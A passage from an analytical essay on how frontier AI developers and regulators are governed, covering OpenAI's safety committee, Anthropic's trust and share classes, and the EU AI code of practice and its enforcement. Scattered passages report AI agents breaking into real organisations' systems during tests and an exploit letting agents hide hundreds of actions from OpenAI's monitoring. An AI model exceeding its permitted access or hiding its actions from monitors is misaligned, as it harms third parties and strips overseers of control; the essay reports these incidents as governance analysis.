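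The public record does not show whether management, the safety committee or either board made any of these decisions. OpenAI used "we" when writing about the training pauses. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision looks most like management's, because the company's researchers raised the concerns and an executive explained the result, but the committee could have insisted on it privately. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes the committee as having the final word on releases such as Astra's in early September. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by then.

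The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the committee works. The clearest test would be the committee blocking a model that management wanted to release, and nobody has reported that happening in 2026. The veto may still have had an effect, since management has less reason to submit a model it expects the committee to stop. The developers in section 1's hypothetical commission won their grace period in the same way, without casting a veto.

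OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws, and the company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. The pauses protected outsiders from agents that OpenAI could not reliably contain, which is a public good, but they also protected OpenAI. The pauses also delayed OpenAI's work, while its competitors did not have to stop.

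### New members and outside checks

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

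Of the members discussed here, Christiano comes unusually close to the public-minded member in Volden and Wiseman's model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In the model, though, a single public-minded member has the most effect when it is his turn to propose. On the committee, Christiano will mostly vote on management's plans, so he also needs colleagues who are willing to reject them.

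His appointment seems to meet Delaware's requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. It may not meet California's requirement, because that document refers to a "current" director and was signed 11 months before he joined.

Christiano kept his post as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government. To avoid a conflict of interest, in that role he will not take part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. The safety committee thus gains an expert whom the government can no longer use for its evaluations, which illustrates the point in section 1 that specialised staff are a rivalrous good.

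The power staff have from being able to leave also depends on how many would go. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. They believed the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is true, the company could manage without three people, whereas in 2023 it had faced losing more than 700.

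Toner discussed the dismissal in November 2026 on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she said she would of course vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also argued that society would be in a bad position if its future depended on one executive being trustworthy, and wanted different structures that involved more people with more perspectives.

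The problem she described in 2023 was that the board didn't know enough, and more directors alone would not have solved it. Her proposals to SRF address it more directly. She wanted companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. OpenAI has allowed some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the research groups METR and Redwood Research described an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

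## Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI's founders, they wanted people without a financial stake to have some power over the company. A separate group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors but does not run the company itself.

According to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*, Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the offer price of $83 valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares ended their first day at $97.17.

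### Who elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's company. Its five classes of shares largely separate voting power from financial stakes. The table draws on accounts of the prospectus in Financial Express, NDTV Profit and the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
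| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with a single share | No |

The general vote decides the other three board seats and most shareholder questions. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can outvote the other three and every public investor combined. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6 per cent of the vote, so the seven control about 61 per cent when they agree.

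The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, and can lose it for misconduct or other "cause". The arrangement starts to end only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. So if four founders left without successors, two of the remaining three could control the general vote.

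KSL reports that after most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders can replace only about a third of a staggered board like this each year, so a hostile buyer who wins one election still faces most of the old directors. Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into authoritarian hands, which is a reason to slow down a takeover. But a staggered board also protects directors who are doing a bad job, and large American companies have mostly moved to electing every director annually.

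Employees' Class E shares will expire together with the founders' share. In Zvi's reading, the trust will then run Anthropic.

The trust has already affected which Nasdaq rules apply to Anthropic. A company counts as "controlled" if one holder can elect most of its board, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She also chairs the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust was supposed to make the board more independent, but it has allowed an executive to sit on a committee that normally helps choose directors. The audit and compensation committees still consist entirely of independent directors.

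### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, is the only one of them still serving. The trust has four trustees, one fewer than intended. The other three are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026, according to CNA.

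Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers who designed the arrangement for Anthropic (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), explains that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing successors. They can also request information from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

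An unnamed source in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) said that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. A trustee who wants to keep that income needs the other trustees' votes, whatever happens to the share price.

### Changing or ending the trust

Morley and his co-authors described three ways to change the trust's powers:

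- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating with directors of their own choosing.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time.

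Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and had not published the details needed to tell whether it could.

The prospectus answers part of this complaint, but not in the trust's favour, since by Zvi's account the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Employees get votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's employees could use their votes in a similar dispute.

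Investors' power to end the trust may also be an advantage. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper in which Fried and Reiter judge Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's, although they don't think it resolves the tension between mission and profit. They see the investors' power as a strength of the design. Investors who can lawfully end an arrangement have less need to do it by withholding money or threatening to leave. The public's remaining protection depends on how hard it is to assemble the required majority, and the founders already hold most of the general vote.

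### The case for a few disinterested voters

Anthropic's main argument in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* is that customers and suppliers can negotiate with the company, but the public cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Shareholders normally have the power to elect, remove and sue directors, so giving some of that power to trustees without a financial stake changes whom the directors have to satisfy. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in daily business, but they could, for example, make sure that managers test new models for catastrophic risks even if a competitor might launch first.

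If the board held back a model to prevent a serious accident, and the delay cut the share price by 10 per cent from the offer price, Dario Amodei's shares would lose almost $2 billion in value. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director in April 2026. He would lose about $1.5 million on the 176,050 shares that Financial Express lists for him, while the trustees would lose nothing.

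In Volden and Wiseman's model, a committee made up entirely of public-minded members would not need to be large, because its proposer would have no reason to trade favours for votes. It may also be easier to find five qualified people without a stake in AI than to find 50. Anthropic gave another reason to start small, suggesting that a young company often works best without too many stakeholders and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The trust therefore began with the right to elect one of five directors.

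However, owning no shares doesn't make a trustee public-minded. Trustees lose no money by opposing a profitable launch, but they may still prefer to stay on good terms with the managers they often meet at board meetings.

The trustees also don't vote on launches. The directors decide, and most of them have a financial interest in the company. OpenAI's 2019 rules limited how many directors could own a stake, while at Anthropic even directors chosen by the trust own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and another of the trust's appointees, owns only 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, but a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth of additional shares.

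### Accountability and expertise

Critics object that a few people who choose their own successors do not answer to the public. Under the terms Morley and his co-authors describe, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust, but the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to consider, cannot. OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so two state attorneys general were able to intervene when OpenAI restructured.

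A public election would not necessarily produce better trustees. Voters would find trustees as hard to judge as an elected AI commissioner, and candidates might need money from companies with a stake in the outcome. But a court, a public authority or an outside organisation could help choose trustees without an election.

Trustees can also have a financial interest in a future job at Anthropic. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Other trustees now know that such a move is possible, which may tempt them to be too friendly to the company, although his move does not show that he was. A ban on working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would reduce that temptation.

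Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in a forum comment that the trustees seemed well placed to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so the risk of losing control of AI. Zvi similarly described the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither comes from AI research, although Narasimhan runs a drug company, which has to test its products before selling them. AI safety experts might ask better questions, but it is hard to find ones without conflicts of interest.

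### The founders' money and the company's bills

The founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have a majority of the general vote and would lose a great deal if the share price fell. They have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which reduces what they personally stand to gain, but a founder might still resist a costly delay because it would leave less money for a cause they care about.

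In its defence, Anthropic says its founders understand the mission better than public investors do and can protect it from pressure for quick profits. The company has sometimes given up revenue. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and told investors it had chosen not to develop image and video generation so it could use its computers for research and safety. The restriction on Mythos Preview is the stronger evidence, since a company short of computing power might skip video for purely commercial reasons.

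The founders' good intentions may matter less as the company's bills grow. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If the directors unanimously decided to stop selling a dangerous model for a year, the company could pay that year's bills from the $131.8 billion it had in cash and short-term investments, but it could not continue the pause for long.

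NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its mission. But Zvi thought the company was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. He also read its core plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic regards as necessary to keep up with its rivals. If the company is right, a board that wanted to slow down would risk losing the business altogether.

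### Control through appointments

The trustees can advise the company on a launch, but the trust's only formal power over the decision is to choose directors. If two of its four directors supported a risky launch, the trustees would have to find replacements, consult the company where its agreements require it, elect them and wait for them to learn enough to vote. Managers might release the model in the meantime. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

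The power to appoint and dismiss directors can influence them even when it isn't used. A director who wants to stay on Anthropic's board, like the scientist on the invented commission in section 1, has a reason to consider the views of whoever can dismiss them. This influence is strongest if the trustees learn about a decision before the board makes it. The 2023 terms gave the trustees advance notice of certain major actions.

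The events of 2026 show how easily the trust can lose its majority. According to Kingston, Anthropic announced on 14 April that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. He thought the company had probably counted Daniela Amodei among them. Jay Kreps, a trust appointee, stepped down on 22 May. That left, by Kingston's count, three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and he had found no date for a replacement. The trust itself fell to three members in August. When the company listed, Amodei moved to one of the seats that the founders and public investors fill, and the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

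People close to Anthropic have disagreed about whether the trust could lead to a dismissal like Sam Altman's. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic during the trust's design, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could. Hadfield's view now seems more convincing. The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but they elect four of the seven directors, and a board normally chooses the chief executive. Such a dismissal would be harder to sustain, though, because the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

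Some legal scholars doubt that companies can solve these problems by designing their own rules. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that the structures of Anthropic and OpenAI may be poorly equipped to ensure safety. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Anthropic set up its committee voluntarily and can presumably abolish it. A legal duty would prevent that, but the law would also have to specify who may sit on the committee and what it can block.

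### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

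The trust had no vote on the change. If Anthropic followed the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and another senior official proposed the change, and the board approved it after consulting the trust. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, because the new policy took effect on 24 February, seven weeks before Anthropic announced that they had become one. So we can't tell from the revision how a board with a majority chosen by disinterested people would have decided.

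A developer that pauses alone bears the whole loss for a benefit that everyone shares, like Bob when he paid for the radio station by himself. That benefit may also be small, because competitors can release equally dangerous models while the developer waits. This is a reasonable argument for dropping the pledge, and a trustee without shares could have accepted it. But competition also gives a company its strongest reason to cut corners, so the pledge now gives way when the public might need it most. Anthropic also stood to earn more by avoiding a pause, and the public record gives little basis for separating that motive from the argument about competitors.

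Anthropic took a similar position on slowing the whole industry. According to Zvi's account of the prospectus, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but would take further steps only if the rest of the industry took them too.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had stopped using some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward.

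These pauses protected organisations that had never agreed to take part in the tests, so they provided a public good at some cost to Anthropic. The trust had no formal power to order the pauses. Its members could advise managers and speak at board meetings, and the directors it elected could also raise the matter. If the board was still evenly split, as in Kingston's count, those directors would have needed the support of at least one of the others to force a pause on managers.

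Managers also had reasons to stop that did not depend on the trust. Anthropic faced the same risk of lawsuits and stricter laws as OpenAI, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. For a few weeks, pausing may have been both safer for outsiders and better for the share price. A longer pause, without a recent accident to prompt it, would be a harder test of the trust, because its directors would have to defend the cost to shareholders who had just paid $83 a share.

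## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other firms' products. The Act describes these duties only briefly, and a code of practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. Very few of the more than a thousand people and organisations that had a say in the code could vote on it.

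According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, invited participants in July 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that nearly 1,000 joined the opening session on 30 September. They came from AI companies, businesses that use the models, universities, civil society and copyright holders' organisations. National governments also sent representatives. By the end, more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part and sent over 1,600 responses to three drafts.

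The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The others covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them inside companies. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, and to balance countries and genders.

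The European Commission explained that participants could speak at the meetings or send written comments within two weeks. They also answered the chairs' questions through online polls. The chairs then decided what to change. Companies that build models had separate workshops with the chairs, starting before the first draft came out in November 2024. The chairs also met representatives of the national governments and the European Parliament.

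The participants could therefore give their views, the chairs had proposal power, and the AI Office had the right to appoint the chairs. If the chairs wanted no favours for themselves, Volden and Wiseman's model would predict a demanding code. But the chairs needed the AI Board to accept their text and companies to sign it.

### The AI Board's vote

The AI Board advises the European Commission on the AI Act, and each of the 27 member states has a seat. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

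Under the rules of procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), each government has one vote and the AI Office has none, although it drafts the agenda and sends out the documents. The Board tries to reach consensus, but any member can demand a formal vote, in which a simple majority of fourteen governments is enough to adopt a text.

When the Board decides in writing, silence counts as agreement. If the AI Office circulates a document and only five governments reply, all of them against it, the document passes by 22 to five. Fourteen governments would have to object, or ask for a meeting, to stop it. This helps whoever prepared the document, especially if a small country's officials have no time to study it.

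The Board had to assess the finished code as a whole, much as members vote under the closed rule described in section 2. It also had little time, because the Commission published the code on 10 July and the duties took effect on 2 August. If the Board had found the code inadequate, companies would have faced new duties without an agreed way to meet them, and the Commission could have written common rules itself. A government that disliked one or two measures therefore had good reason to accept the whole code.

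Some governments wanted more influence over the text before the final vote. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) record that members welcomed the changes in the third draft, but that several asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The minutes don't name the governments that spoke, and members agreed that anyone who wanted a position recorded would have to say so, so outsiders can't easily tell which governments pushed for which changes.

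Two other bodies can advise but have no vote on the code. One of them, the scientific panel, supports the AI Office and national authorities. It has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond. The panel needs its secretariat's agreement even on its own rules of procedure, under *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025).

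The advisory forum brings together companies, civil society and researchers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), its members elected two co-chairs in November 2026. The co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and the one from the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial views.

Neither the panel nor the forum could help with the drafts. In March 2025, when the third draft was already out, the Commission was still preparing the call for panel members and planning the forum. Both bodies may have more influence when the AI Office reviews the code, which it intends to do at least every two years.

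Governments used to take turns chairing the Board, but under rules it endorsed in November 2026, members will elect a chair for two years. The chair is consulted about the agenda and can declare a consensus unless someone objects, so a longer term could help governments balance the AI Office's influence more consistently.

### How three provisions changed

The drafts changed a good deal between November 2024 and July 2025. Some changes made vague duties more precise, while others reduced the work required of companies.

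#### Which risks companies must assess

The first draft's list of systemic risks covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft still required companies to consider cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, but made discrimination optional. Technology companies had wanted a narrower list. Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against the change.

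The final code has the same four compulsory risks, but it also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission's summary, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), lists threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of advanced models must address. The critics recovered some of what they had lost, though a company can more easily conclude that a risk is minor when the company is the one that identifies it.

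The shorter list saved every advanced developer money and left people at risk of discrimination with less protection. A reasonable argument for it is that whether a model discriminates depends partly on how it is used, for instance in choosing job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. That argument is weaker for now because the EU has postponed most of those rules until December 2027.

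#### External evaluation

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but does not specify that outsiders must do it. The first draft of the code asked for independent expert testing in fairly general terms. Later drafts set a more definite requirement to use outside evaluators before releasing a model, with exceptions. Large developers, including Google, objected that compulsory outside testing went beyond the law.

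The final code keeps outside evaluation but exempts a company whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or that cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching for one. The first exception avoids duplicate work and mainly helps companies that release many versions of a model. The second is understandable while qualified evaluators are so scarce, but it could reward a company for searching late or offering poor terms.

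This provision is the closest of the three to a common programme, because it gives regulators evidence that does not come only from the developer. It also seems to have had an effect beyond the code. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, describes testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act itself.

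#### Copyright

European law lets copyright holders refuse the use of their work for training, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Earlier drafts of the code called for developers to check whether datasets they got from other companies complied with these refusals. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to find out, and the final code dropped the measure. Developers must still respect the refusals when they collect material from the web themselves.

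Developers had complained that the copyright chapter went further than the law, while a group of rights holders' organisations said they would prefer no code to the third draft. The change benefited any developer that buys or downloads ready-made datasets, at the expense of authors, publishers and musicians. But they too had a private interest in the outcome. The chairs were dividing costs between two interested groups, so we can't simply treat a stricter rule as the public good and a looser one as a favour to developers.

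None of the three changes names a company. Relief that every provider can use is closer to a club good than to an exemption for one firm. But the safety chapter covers very few providers, so a well-informed drafter could have listed nearly all the developers that would save money on outside evaluation.

### The complaint about privileged access

On 30 April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Separate workshops let developers discuss the text with the chairs in a much smaller group, while charities and universities had to compete with hundreds of other participants for attention.

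In one of the papers, Meta criticised the second draft as "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

The groups also complained that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They said the Commission had failed to respond when they first raised it, according to *GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025).

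The Commission had called the process inclusive and transparent. It had justified the workshops by saying that developers were the code's main addressees, and had promised other participants minutes of the discussions. Seven weeks before the investigation came out, the chairs wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

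The chairs needed developers' knowledge, but they could have asked for it with a few academics or campaigners present. Minutes help people find out what developers asked for, but a summary written afterwards doesn't let anyone challenge a doubtful claim before the chairs act on it.

Extra access gave developers an opportunity to weaken the code, but that alone doesn't establish how much of the weakening came from the workshops. The American government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and some measures may have been legally vulnerable because they went beyond the Act. A better test would be to check whether the next draft adopted each request developers made in the workshops, and whether anyone else had asked for the same thing. Meta refused to sign the final version, so at least one developer did not get everything it wanted.

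### Signing, signing in part or refusing

The code is voluntary, so a company could take part in the drafting for ten months and then decline to sign. It would still have to obey the Act and show in some other way that it did. The European Commission says it will focus on whether companies that sign follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and more predictable enforcement for them.

Developers can influence the code's text without a vote because they can refuse to sign it. Suppose following the code would cost a developer €10 million a year, and proving compliance another way would cost €15 million. The developer would sign. If the chairs added an outside evaluation that cost €7 million, the code would become the more expensive option and the developer would refuse. If they scaled the evaluation back to €4 million, the developer would sign.

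Another developer, with fewer lawyers, might have to pay €25 million for the alternative. It would sign either version, so it has no such leverage. If the chairs want both developers to sign, the first developer's alternative limits what they can ask. The option to refuse therefore gives the most leverage to companies that can easily manage without the code, which probably include the largest ones.

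This leverage resembles that of OpenAI's employees in 2023. The chairs could publish a code that nobody signed, but it would do little to make advanced models safer.

Groups without models to withhold could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process in the spring of 2025 because it thought the drafts neglected the risks to reliable information, but the drafting continued. Its departure could embarrass the Commission but did not reduce the number of models the code would cover.

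The Commission also had some leverage. It warned that companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information, and it could impose common rules if the process failed. However, its powers to enforce these duties did not begin until August 2026, a year after most companies had to decide. Refusing therefore carried fairly minor consequences while the companies were bargaining.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal to sign freed it from the code's terms but did not stop them from taking effect for the signatories.

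Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, after criticising the copyright provisions. It must show in other ways that it meets its duties on copyright and transparency. Because companies could sign individual chapters, xAI probably accepted the safety chapter when it might otherwise have refused the whole code. But this also prevented the Commission from using the benefits of the safety chapter to persuade companies to accept the copyright chapter.

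Companies still have leverage over the code after the first round of signatures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign again whenever the text changes. Anyone adding a costly safety measure to the code will therefore have to consider which companies might leave.

### The signatories' taskforce

Signing also brings continued access to the regulator. Signatories can join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, and the taskforce meets at least once a year. It can comment on the Commission's guidance and may collect views from outsiders, but only signatories are members. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with safety and copyright, according to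 CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

The taskforce has influence because it helps the AI Office decide what words such as "adequate" or "reasonable" mean in practice, although it can't change the code by voting. For example, if the office asks how long a developer should search for an outside evaluator and every company on the taskforce suggests two weeks, the office may come to regard two weeks as normal. An evaluator or a consumer group might have asked for two months.

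The AI Office has promised to register the meetings and still holds formal public consultations on its guidance, where others can object. But they may see a proposal only after the companies have discussed it. The drafting included far more kinds of participants than the taskforce does, even though the code's general terms leave many difficult decisions until later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

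On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand changes and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The AI Board can advise on enforcement, but the Commission does not need a majority of member states to open a case against a developer.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. This second set bears out the Commission's warning that companies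 that did not engage would receive more formal attention.

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not publicly used any of these powers against OpenAI or Anthropic.

Instead, it sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told ECO in early November that these were about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

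In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups pointed out that the strictest duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has begun to seek other sources of information. Mätzler notes that it has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on the models. People outside the taskforce can use these channels to be heard, although the Commission decides whether to act on what they report.

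The Commission has also prepared for long disputes. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A company would then gain less by delaying its answers.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps starting as late as January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Both companies have signed the code, but that would not protect them from a case. They could argue that the break-ins happened during research, which the Act partly exempts, but the same sources said the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess the risks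 of that research.

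## The European committees that write AI standards

The code of practice applies to general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act relies on technical standards. National standards bodies from 34 countries adopt these standards by formal vote. Companies, unions and consumer groups have no vote of their own at the European level, but they help write the drafts, and many companies also belong to the national bodies that vote.

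### What a standard is worth to a firm

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and allow human oversight, but it leaves many details open. For example, it requires the risk that remains after a supplier has taken precautions to be "acceptable", without saying how much risk that is. The Commission can ask European standards organisations to fill in such details with a harmonised standard. If the Commission then approves the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must assume that firms that follow it meet the duties it covers. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, calls this a legal presumption of conformity.

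If a firm's recruitment software rejects slightly more women than men, the firm has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and may have to defend its answer to a regulator. When there is a listed standard, the firm can follow its steps instead, and the regulator has to show that something is still wrong. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), suppliers of most high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so no outsider needs to check the software before it goes on sale.

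Firms may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but this is usually harder. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what the Act requires in practice.

### Who drafts and who votes

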